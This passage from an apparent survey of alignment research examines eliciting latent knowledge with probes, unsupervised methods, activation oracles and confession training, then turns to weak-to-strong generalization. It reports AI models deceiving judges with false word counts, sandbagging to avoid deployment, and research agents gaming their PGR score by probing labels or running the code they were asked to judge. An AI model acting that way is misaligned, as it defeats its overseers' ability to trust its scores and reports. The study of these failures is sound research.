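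A reporter can also translate the predictor's state faithfully but read the wrong variable. Suppose the predictor has a million yes/no variables, one of which records whether the diamond is in the vault, and the others vary from scene to scene like independent coin flips. With 15 labelled scenes, about 30 of the wrong variables will match every label by chance. With 40 scenes, almost certainly none will. More labels eliminate these accidental matches, but not a variable such as "the camera shows the diamond" if it agrees with the right one in every scene that people can label. A reporter that reads this variable accurately reports what the predictor represents about the camera, not whether the diamond is in the vault.

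A more flexible dictionary makes the problem worse. A reporter could work out what a person would say and then choose meanings for the predictor's variables that make the statement true. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that such meanings exist for any consistent set of statements in first-order logic, as long as there are enough objects to serve as meanings.

Christiano and colleagues exclude these reporters by defining the direct translator as one that uses the real correspondence between the predictor's variables and human concepts. They acknowledge that they cannot precisely specify this correspondence and have no general argument that it exists. For the simplicity penalty to work, the right dictionary therefore has to be shorter than every wrong dictionary that fits the labels, in addition to t(P) < c.

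### Testing the simplicity conjecture

The simplicity conjecture is only partly defined when judged by the five questions for alignment conjectures. Description length is exact once someone has chosen a language, but the right dictionary has no definition, and Christiano and colleagues offer only informal criteria for what a predictor knows. It is also unsettled which predictors the conjecture covers. The version that covers every conceivable predictor is false if description lengths grow as they do in the Game of Life example. A guarantee would need a narrower version about the predictors that training produces.

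That version would be hard to refute directly, because someone who found a short simulator for a trained predictor would also have to prove that no translator is equally short.

Some contestants suggested using simulated worlds to train reporters, not just to test them. The Alignment Research Center objected that a reporter may translate honestly in a simulation but not in the real world, and that building simulations realistic enough to remove this doubt is prohibitively difficult.

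Results from small predictors could be especially misleading, because the translator may get longer as the predictor grows while c stays the same. In the invented example, a researcher who studied predictors of solid objects and of molecules would find the translator shorter both times. The only sign of trouble would be that the translator grew from 100,000 to 500,000 bits.

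## Do models trained on easy questions answer hard ones honestly?

If the simplicity conjecture holds, a reporter trained on questions people can answer will stay honest on questions they can't. To test versions of this prediction on language models, researchers train a reporter on cases with reliable labels, then score it on cases where the truth differs from what a supervisor believes. For the second set, they either withhold answers they already have or build a model that gives known falsehoods.

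In many of these experiments the reporter is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, which are the numbers its internal units produce as it processes a text. Most probes are linear, meaning they take a weighted sum of the activations. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. Probes are often scored by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A score below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false statements above true ones.

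A high score on ordinary test questions is not enough to identify a direct translator, because a human simulator gives the same answers, and so does a probe that only predicts the model's output.

### Early searches for a truth direction

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), appends "Yes" and "No" to each question and trains a probe to give the two resulting statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimizes the average of

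(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The left-hand term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the other keeps the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. Averaged over ten data sets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Starting the prompt with a list of wrong answers lowered one model's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS still scored 83.8%. On these questions, CCS could therefore separate the truth from the model's output but not from human belief, because people can answer all of them.

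The CCS formula doesn't favor truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes/no property h of the questions satisfies it perfectly. Setting p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms zero, even if h is whether the question has an even number of letters. Inductive bias then determines which property the probe finds. In one test on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. Several unsupervised methods, including many runs of CCS, sorted the reviews by the added word and did no better than chance at identifying which reviews were positive.

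The same methods also failed when the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, predicting her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This looks like a human simulator, although Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched. They expected later methods based on consistency to have similar problems. Representing what various groups of people believe helps a model predict internet text, and those beliefs are also consistent.

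In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of twelve data sets so that they answer correctly when the prompt mentions "Alice" and make systematic errors when it mentions "Bob". For example, when the prompt mentions "Bob", the models accept a sum if its first digit is one too high. In the main test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with "Alice" in the prompt, and applied them to the hardest quarter, with "Bob" in the prompt.

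The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. Probes trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53, and probes trained and tested on Alice's answers scored 0.87, so the best probe recovered about 75% of the gap between them. When the difficulty did not change, the same method recovered 89%. CCS recovered 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when trained on everything, so it lost its supposed advantage of needing no labels. Probes on the later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead of the truth.

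This design separates the truth from Bob's beliefs, but Bob is a poor stand-in for a human supervisor because he is wrong on easy questions as well as hard ones. No one in the experiment is reliable on easy questions but mistaken on hard ones, as a supervisor might be. Alice is always right, so a probe that simulated her instead of tracking the truth would also have passed.

### Labels from internal coherence

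CCS asks only that an answer be consistent with its negation. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used a stronger requirement, that a pretrained model be able to predict each label in a data set from all the others. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for the set of labels with the highest value of

U = αP − I,

where P is the sum of the log probabilities the model gives to each label in light of the rest, I is the number of contradictions, and α is a weight. The search starts from a few random labels, usually eight, and adds or revises one at a time. Without I, the method can do well by giving every example the same label. The experimenters then fine-tune the model on the labels it has produced.

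They compared ICM with CCS and with training on labels from outside, using Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters for arithmetic and 70 billion for misconceptions and helpfulness:

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to arithmetic problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Judging answers to questions that invite misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
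| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's labels) |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | – | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

Wen and colleagues at first thought the results too good to be true and reran the method on files with the labels removed.

The blog-post task comes closest to distinguishing a translator from a simulator. Five human annotators were right about 60% of the time, so a model imitating their judgments would have scored about the same, while ICM's labels led to nearly 80% accuracy. But writers often reveal their gender online, so a pretrained model could have learned from human text how style relates to gender. On the other tasks, careful people generally know the answer, so the results would look the same if ICM had found what a careful person would say.

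ICM finds only concepts that are salient to the model, meaning prominent in how it already organizes the examples. Wen and colleagues invented a poetry judge who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing at this judge's preferences. ICM will therefore give honest answers to hard questions only if truth is more salient to the model than human opinion on those questions.

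They also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched an assistant trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. A production reward model scored both assistants, so the comparison cannot reveal dishonesty that such a model would miss.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) relates methods like ICM to description length. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's answers, so the most coherent answers have the shortest description when the pretrained model serves as the description language. Suppose the model gives the true answers to a set of questions a joint probability of 2^−40 and the popular answers 2^−30. The true answers then take 40 bits and the popular ones 30, so coherence selects the popular ones. The paper proves that self-improvement succeeds when the pretrained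 model approximates the process that generated the data well. This is a substantial condition for a model that learned from human writing and must answer questions people get wrong.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran harder tests of this family of methods. Using Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, they compared CCS and other unsupervised methods with a probe trained on the easy task of comparing the sizes of numbers. They did not run ICM, but they included a prompting method that needs less compute and that earlier work had found about as accurate.

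When a character in an arithmetic prompt agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than five points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than two. A translator's answers would not have depended on the character's opinion, so this test separates the two reporters, and the methods behaved somewhat more like the simulator. Another test was about whether political statements were factually correct. All the methods except some ensembles of probes gave answers that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts.

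The easy-task probe did better at detecting malicious computer commands. With the larger model, it reached an AUROC of 0.87, while no other method exceeded 0.75 when at least 99% of its training examples were safe. With the smaller model, it reached only 0.67. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures would go unnoticed in real use, because nobody would have the correct labels that revealed them here.

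### Whether truth and deception probes transfer

If a model has one general representation of truth, a probe trained on one subject should work on others. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), linear probes trained on one task mostly failed on the rest. They transferred only between tasks whose probes pointed in similar directions. The paper calls most pairs of probes near-orthogonal, although its threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.5, or an angle of 60 degrees.

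Results were more mixed in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), which reports experiments on Llama-3.3-70B. Probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on, and transferred well among five types of truth. They failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, or lies in an "expectation-inverted" setting. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths, well below chance, but a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one.

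Sycophancy matters most here, because the user's belief and the truth differ. The model's activations contained a direction that worked for both ordinary and sycophantic statements, but training on ordinary statements did not find it. To find it, the experimenters needed labels from cases where people are likely to be misled. Probes transferred better between ordinary and sycophantic statements in base models than in chat models, so chat training seems to have made the models represent sycophancy less like other kinds of falsehood.

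*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies a small-scale version of the translator and simulator problem, with a model's output in place of a person's belief. The model was trained with rewards to deceive. Its output matches the truth in compliant contexts and is the exact opposite in deceptive ones. Labels from compliant contexts therefore don't determine whether a probe learns to track the truth or the output, and probes trained only on them fail when the model deceives. A probe trained on both contexts recovered the truth perfectly from activations at the same position.

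Probes that try to detect lying directly have a similar record. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's lies about geography perfectly distinguished lies from honest answers about science and history. However, the lies shared a template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) changed the domain more thoroughly. In models with 12 and 27 billion parameters, transferred probes scored 0.336 and 0.425 below probes trained on the new domain, even at the best layer. Probes trained on more varied styles reached about 0.98 on held-out data, but they may have learned more robust cues about the prompt instead of deception.

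Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for the part of a probe that transfers to new data. They split the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into principal components, the directions along which the training examples vary most. Probes restricted to a small set of these components did nearly as well on new data as probes trained on that data. It is hard to know which components to keep, so they had a language model examine the examples at the extremes of each component and judge whether the contrast looked like deception in general. Choosing components this way closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary transferred probe and the ideal one on reports about insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

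The judge in that experiment prefers directions that people can describe, which is an inductive bias the labels don't provide. Such a judge might have trouble distinguishing "deceptive" from "would look deceptive to a well-informed reader". None of these deception experiments can distinguish the two, because a reader with the relevant facts could recognize every lie in them.

### Models that read activations

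A linear probe answers only one question. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues trained more flexible reporters, called activation oracles. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations and a question in ordinary English as input, and writes an answer. It is trained on a wide range of question-answering tasks, whereas earlier techniques needed tools built for each task. The oracle is then tested on models whose activations it wasn't trained on, such as one fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without stating it and one that fine-tuning has made misaligned. It therefore has to generalize from information that its training questions cover to information that the fine-tuned model doesn't put into words.

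An oracle could answer well without extracting the model's knowledge. Activations contain much information about the text that produced them, so an oracle might reconstruct the text and answer as any reader would. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this the text-inversion confound. Such an oracle would effectively be a human simulator. Only questions whose answers a reader couldn't infer from the text can expose it. The secret word is a weak example of such a question, because a reader might guess it from the hints.

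According to the paper, present oracles also hallucinate and give vague answers, and there is no way to verify what they say. Its suggested changes include better training conversations and using activations from several layers.

An oracle's report of no tampering is also hard to interpret, because the model may not represent any tampering, or the oracle may be unable to report it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between concepts that are present in the activations and concepts that the oracle can put into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

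### Training models to confess

*How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to answer a request and then write a confession about its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward for its answer and earn more by admitting that it cheated.

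The reward model has no correct labels, so the method depends on a premise about what training finds. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, call honesty "the path of least resistance", meaning the easiest way to maximize the expected reward for a confession. Let h be the chance that a false confession fools the judge, and q the chance that the judge accepts an honest one. Honesty pays better when

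q > h.

In one example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of passing the tests by cheating, so it cheats. Lying in the confession might also work half the time. But the model can easily show how it cheated, and a specific admission is easy for the judge to check, so q, the chance that an honest confession succeeds, may be well above 50%.

When q is clearly greater than h, the reward favors honesty and the argument depends little on inductive bias. When the judge can't verify an admission even after the model makes it, q and h may be nearly equal, and a lie as short as "I complied" takes no effort to produce. In that case, the premise becomes another version of the simplicity conjecture.

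OpenAI tested the model on data sets unlike its training data, designed to make it scheme, cheat, break instructions or hallucinate. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this figure as a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model broke its instructions. It would be about 9% if the model broke them in half of all cases, and 22% if it broke them in a fifth.

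The most direct test of the premise used a weak judge. The model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and the judge was bad at counting words. During training, the model learned to fool the judge by writing false word counts after its sentences. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model confessed to nearly every violation. The judge believed the false counts before it saw a confession, so the confessions matched the truth rather than the judge's initial belief. This is evidence against a reporter that simulates the judge's first impression. But once a confession had pointed out the fault, the judge could check it, so a reporter that simulated the judge's belief after seeing the evidence would also have confessed.

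Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a later, somewhat improved round of training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was much more likely to admit that its bad behavior had made it fail an objective. For sandbagging, however, such full admissions became less common. Most cases where the model fell short of a full admission were borderline: it admitted giving wrong answers but did not explain that it was trying to stay below a score that would prevent its deployment.

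OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions to ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed. Such misses don't count against the premise, because a translator can't report what a model doesn't represent. The sandbagging cases are harder to dismiss. Anyone who knows the right answer can spot a wrong one, but the model's motive for giving it may be detectable only from its internal state. Barak and colleagues also note that a model might answer everything in the confession's fixed format honestly and still leave out faults that nobody thought to ask about.

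### Planted and natural knowledge

Experimenters usually know the truth in these tests because they planted either errors or knowledge in the model. They planted errors in the quirky models, whose base models had learned much of the subject matter in pretraining. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) planted knowledge by training a model to describe a secret word that never appeared in its training data or prompt. They recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internal activity.

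The same researchers extended this work in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) with three families of models that use a fact but deny knowing it. One writes replies suited to a female user and denies knowing the user's gender. In every setting, the most effective techniques had an auditor write the opening words of a reply and let the model continue. Because the facts emerged this easily, the results may understate how hard it is to elicit knowledge a model has built up over pretraining. They could also overstate the difficulty, since these models were trained to deny what they knew and an ordinary model might not be.

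How experimenters train a behavior into a model affects how well probes recover the truth. When Mallen and colleagues varied the wording of the prompts for one quirky model, the average share of the gap that probes recovered fell from 63% to 41%, and for CCS it fell from 67% to about zero. Surrounding the varied wording with a standard question reversed most of the loss.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compares lies a model tells spontaneously with lies it is instructed to tell. Probes trained and tested on responses with instructed lies were right every time, while those trained and tested on spontaneous lies were right about 92% of the time. Probes trained on spontaneous lies detected instructed ones with 98% accuracy at one layer. Transfer in the other direction was less reliable, as probes trained on the prompts that asked for lies reached 87% accuracy at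 that layer but did no better than guessing at two earlier ones. Instructed lies seem to be easier to detect, so results from them probably overstate how well a probe would detect spontaneous ones.

Planted knowledge also differs from the knowledge that worried Christiano and colleagues, and more realistic training might not remove the difference. People can state secret words, genders and wrong sums in a sentence, so the dictionary from the model's representation of them to human concepts may be short, whereas the counterexamples Christiano and colleagues describe depend on a very long one. Experimenters can plant only facts they can already express, so these tests cover only the cases where the simplicity conjecture was most plausible from the start.

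## Do strong models trained by weak supervisors learn what was intended?

Experimenters can study mistaken labels without adding the mistakes deliberately, by having a small model label the training data for a larger one. The small model gets some labels wrong because it is less capable. If the larger model (the student) outperforms the small one (the supervisor), the result is called weak-to-strong generalization.

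The weak-to-strong conjecture is that a strong model already represents the intended task, so imperfect labels are enough to get it to do that task without copying the labels' errors. Burns and colleagues, who introduced the idea in 2023, give the example of a model that can write complicated code. Such a model should intuitively also know whether its code does what the user asked. Its supervisors then only need to indicate what they want from what it already knows.

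Like the human simulator, a student that repeats its supervisor's mistakes fits the labels better than one that does the intended task. For the conjecture to hold, inductive bias must therefore outweigh a difference in training loss, not just break a tie between functions that fit equally well.

### Performance gap recovered

The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

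PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

Here "weak" is the supervisor's accuracy, "student" is the accuracy of the strong model trained on the supervisor's labels, and "ceiling" is the accuracy of the same strong model trained on correct labels. If these are 60%, 75% and 90%, the student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so the PGR is 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student is only as accurate as its supervisor, 1 if it matches the ceiling, and negative if it is less accurate than its supervisor.

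A student can have a high PGR and still copy the supervisor's errors in the cases that matter most. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions about whether programs are safe, and 40 of the programs contain a kind of security flaw that the supervisor always misses. With the accuracies above, the supervisor makes 400 errors and the ceiling model makes 100. A student that makes 160 errors has a PGR of 0.8, but its errors could include all 40 of these programs. A student with a PGR of 1 makes 100 errors, which could also include all 40.

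The measure is also unstable when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. If the supervisor scores 88% and the ceiling is 90%, a one-point fluctuation in the student's accuracy changes the PGR by 0.5.

### The original experiments

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, with amounts of pretraining compute that spanned seven orders of magnitude. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. They tried this on three kinds of task:

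- The language tasks were 22 sets of yes/no questions on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text.
- The chess task was to give the best first move in a puzzle.
- The reward-modeling task was to predict which of several ChatGPT replies a person had preferred. Developers use models that make such predictions to train assistants.

Students almost always did better than their supervisors, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the task:

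| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | Change that helped most | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | A loss term that rewards confidence | Median PGR rose from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, and above 0.4 for some small gaps in size | A chain of intermediate models, each supervising the next | Higher PGR, especially for larger students |
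| Reward modeling | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the text of the replies, without the preferences | PGR rose by about 0.1 to 0.2 |

The confidence term reinforces the student's own answer when the student is confident, even if the supervisor's label contradicts that answer. This makes the student less likely to copy label errors it could have detected. The term slightly hurt small students and had little effect when student and supervisor were close in size. It can help only if the student's confident answers are more reliable than the labels they override.

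No method worked well on all three kinds of task. The weak results on reward modeling are especially concerning for alignment, because that task most resembles how developers train assistants. Burns and colleagues concluded that training with human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

### Copied errors

A student that answered every yes/no question correctly would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right. Students trained with plain fine-tuning often agreed with their supervisors noticeably more than that, so they must have copied some of the errors.

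More training can make the copying worse. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the first pass through the training examples was over. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have given a PGR about 0.15 higher than training to the end, but finding that moment requires correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also concludes that students should not be trained too long on weak labels, based on error bounds and experiments with language models. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that some theories of why students outperform their supervisors simply assume that training stops before the student has absorbed all the errors.

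More encouragingly, larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, despite having more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the mistakes of smaller models, at least when training data are limited. In their early experiments with artificial errors, students generalized better when the errors were harder to imitate.

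They also tested whether weak labels change what a model represents, apart from how it answers. A linear probe trained with correct labels on the original strong model averaged 72% accuracy across several language tasks. After the model was fine-tuned on weak labels, the same kind of probe reached 78%, while fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the weakly supervised model's own answers. The flawed labels had therefore made the right answers easier to read from the model's representations, even though the model didn't always give those answers. This supports the conjecture's claim that weak labels can draw out a strong model's knowledge, but not its claim that the strong model avoids learning the supervisor's errors.

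### Small models as stand-ins for people

One reason these results could be too optimistic is that human errors may be easier for a student to imitate than a small model's errors. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they will have learned from so much human text. The students in these experiments had no comparable reason to learn what errors a small language model makes. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors in these experiments, but they might copy more when the supervisors are people.

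The other difference is that the students' pretraining data may already have contained examples of the target skill. It probably included simple science questions with good human answers, much like those in one of the tests. The largest models could also do many of the language tasks well with just five examples in the prompt, so the knowledge was fairly easy to draw out. Superhuman knowledge may be harder to draw out, because no person has written it down.

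Burns and colleagues tested whether weak supervision still works when pretraining contains no examples of the task. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise models pretrained with DINO, which learns from images without labels. These models became much more accurate than AlexNet, so pretraining on worked examples is not essential. However, people can easily recognize the objects in these images, so the test does not cover knowledge that people lack.

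### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

The original experiments drew the supervisor's training data and the student's from the same source. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when the supervisor has to label an unfamiliar kind of data, like a radiologist reading scans from a new machine. They trained supervisors on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and had them label ImageNet-C, which contains photographs corrupted in 19 ways. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 kinds of corruption.

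Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors. The student first trains on examples where all of them agree, then learns how much weight to give each supervisor as it continues to train. It usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, without access to correct labels. Jeon and colleagues report that RAVEN improved on the best alternative by 55% in image classification, 57% in text classification and 33% in preference learning.

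RAVEN depends on the supervisors making different mistakes. If they share a blind spot, they will agree on a wrong answer, and the student will treat that example as easy. In the main experiments, the supervisors differed in the random seed used to train them. People with the same training or culture could share many more errors.

These experiments also gave only the supervisor unfamiliar data. The student was trained and tested on the same kind of corrupted photograph, so the results provide little evidence about how a student performs when conditions change after training.

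The data may also contain a misleading pattern that both models can learn. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies such patterns in supervisors and unlabeled data, where they might be tied to demographic groups or data collection methods. It proposes retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident. Like the confidence term, this works only if confident answers are usually right.

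### Errors in the supervisor's blind spots

If a student's errors are concentrated where its supervisor is uncertain, the supervisor can't detect or correct them. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, tested whether errors concentrate there when the student has a second objective that conflicts with the supervisor's. They trained students to prefer harmless replies, using 4,000 examples labelled by a weaker model. The models included several sizes of GPT-2 and OPT, and later Mistral-7B. In one version, the student received an extra reward each time it made a harmful choice in training. In a more realistic version, it also trained on 4,000 examples that favored helpful replies.

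The second objective made the student get some test cases wrong that it would otherwise have got right. Yang and colleagues sorted these lost cases by what each model knew. They counted a model as knowing a case if, after training on correct labels, it gave the right answer a probability of at least 0.75. Their "deception score" is the share of lost cases that the strong model knew and the weak model did not. For example, if there are 100 lost cases and 30 of them are ones that only the strong model knew, the score is 0.3.

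When the models learned to predict preferences, all the scores were around or above 0.2, and some exceeded 0.5. Scores rose as the gap between the two models widened. Some increase is expected because a stronger model knows more cases that the weak one doesn't. But where Yang and colleagues compared the two trends, they found that the scores grew faster than the share of such cases, and they infer that stronger models are more prone to deceive.

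A simpler mechanism than deception could produce the same scores. In this experiment, the weak model's labels were probabilities, and they were close to 0.5 where it was unsure. Such labels pull the student's own probabilities toward 0.5, where a slight push from another objective is enough to change its answer. The word "deception" suggests that the student tracks what its supervisor knows and takes advantage of it, but under this mechanism the student wouldn't need any representation of the supervisor's knowledge.

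The pattern persisted when students saw only which reply the weak model preferred, without probabilities, and also when they trained only on cases the weak model had labelled correctly and with high confidence. Yang and colleagues suggest that students may infer the supervisor's weak areas from which examples it provides. But removing the uncertain cases also leaves the student with no guidance on them, so the second objective could still have its largest effect there. The pattern is a safety problem under either explanation, because the damage occurs where the supervisor can't detect it, but the two explanations differ in what might fix it. Using an intermediate model between the weak and strong ones lowered the scores somewhat, perhaps because it could label some cases correctly that the weak model could not.

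Students also made errors in these areas when there was no conflicting objective. Yang and colleagues acknowledge they could not tell whether this was deception or the result of more wrong labels there.

### Confident mistakes

In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) looked for a warning sign of such errors. For each pair of replies, they scored from 0 to 1 how strongly a model favors the reply that people preferred. A student counts as confidently wrong if it scores below 0.25, and its supervisor counts as uncertain if it scores between 0.25 and 0.75. They measured the share of the student's errors that meet both conditions.

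The study compared two ways of training each model: supervised fine-tuning on preferred replies and reinforcement learning against a reward model. All the models came from the Llama family, and the data came from two human preference datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF.

| Training of the weak model | Training of the student | Blind-spot share, PKU-SafeRLHF | Blind-spot share, HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
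| Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | 0.002 | 0.023 |
| Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | 0.019 | 0.162 |
| Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning | 0.006 | 0.040 |
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 0.457 | 0.073 |

Some of the student's errors were confident mistakes on questions where the supervisor was unsure. With the same kind of supervisor and the same data, the share of such errors was always higher when the student trained with reinforcement learning, and in the worst case it was nearly half. The supervisor's training also affected the share, but when the student used reinforcement learning, the effect went in opposite directions on the two data sets.

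The variance of the student's scores was the best predictor of the blind-spot share, with a rank correlation of 0.929, or 0.893 without the most extreme result. Osooli and colleagues call this finding exploratory because it covers only eight combinations of training and data. Some of the correlation follows from the definitions. A student whose scores all stay near 0.5 can't be confidently wrong, and when scores spread out, more of them can fall below 0.25. The variance might still be useful as a warning, but calculating it requires knowing which reply people preferred in each pair. Osooli and colleagues also have not shown that reducing the variance would reduce the errors.

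Confident mistakes are a particular problem for methods that favor the student's answers over its supervisor's. In the worst case in the table, a loss term that reinforced confident answers would also have reinforced many of the errors.

### AI agents that search for better methods

Several methods from 2026 no longer train the student simply to match a weak model's output. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that direct imitation limits the student's ability and degrades skills it already has. It instead creates a new teacher by taking the difference between two models below the student's level, one stronger than the other, and adding it to the student's own base model. *Allspark* (2026) describes other methods that transfer what a weak model learned in training, rather than everything it does. This could spare the student many of the weak model's limitations, but if the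 weak model learned a wrong rule, the transfer would include that rule.

The largest reported gain came from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the task of raising the PGR for a student with 4 billion parameters and a supervisor with 500 million. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods for predicting which chat replies people prefer, and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

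One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, started from CCS, the unsupervised search for a truth direction. It gave more weight to weak labels that agreed with the CCS probe, then adjusted the student so that its preference between two replies was confident and did not depend on their order. Methods like this add a preference for consistent answers instead of relying on the student's natural tendency to ignore errors. The agents chose this inductive bias because it raised the score.

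That choice required correct labels. The agents could not see the labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose among methods. The 0.97 is therefore probably an overestimate of how well the method would do on new data. People supervising a superhuman model would also have no such score to guide their search.

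Tests on other tasks are more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. When the researchers applied one of the top methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, accuracy rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They tried only one idea and a simple way of reading the model's preferences, so a better attempt might succeed.

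The agents also raised their scores in ways nobody wanted. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor. Others ran the code they were supposed to judge, or found the correct label by changing a single prediction and checking the score. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. None of the researchers had predicted the tricks, and patching the environment led to new ones.

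### Capability and intended behavior

A strong model trained on weak labels could reach its full capability without learning the intended behavior, which is to do what its supervisors wanted, even on inputs they couldn't label. In chess the two are the same, because the supervisor wants only the best move. But a coding assistant might become much better than its supervisors at writing programs that run correctly, while still including security flaws that none of them would recognize.

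Most of the experiments test capability. PGR measures average accuracy on questions with known answers, weighting harmless and dangerous errors equally. Reward modeling is closer to intended behavior because the target is what people want, but the score still covers only comparisons people could make. The blind-spot experiments test more directly for errors a supervisor would miss, but their students only choose between two written replies and don't act over a long period or in situations where mistakes have consequences.

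None of these experiments could expose a schemer, because a schemer might have a PGR of 1 on every test. Researchers could learn more about ordinary students by reporting how many of the supervisor's errors the student repeats, separately for minor and serious errors. Burns and colleagues measured how often the student agreed with the supervisor on questions the supervisor got wrong, but didn't separate the errors by seriousness.

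### How testable the conjecture is

Judged by the five questions for alignment conjectures, the weak-to-strong conjecture has an exact measure of success, the PGR, which anyone with the models and labels can calculate. Its premise is inexact because nobody has defined what it means for a model to "already represent" the intended task. Burns and colleagues list finding a good definition of "salience" as an open problem.

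The conjecture's scope is also unclear. If it covers every task and every weak supervisor, the results on 11 kinds of corrupted photograph refute it for plain fine-tuning. A single set of experiments could also refute a narrower version, which might specify a family of models, a training method, a set of tasks and a minimum PGR. As with the simulated vault, someone could explain away a failure by arguing that the student never represented the task. The ceiling model only partly tests this excuse, because training on correct labels may also teach the strong model something it did not already represent.

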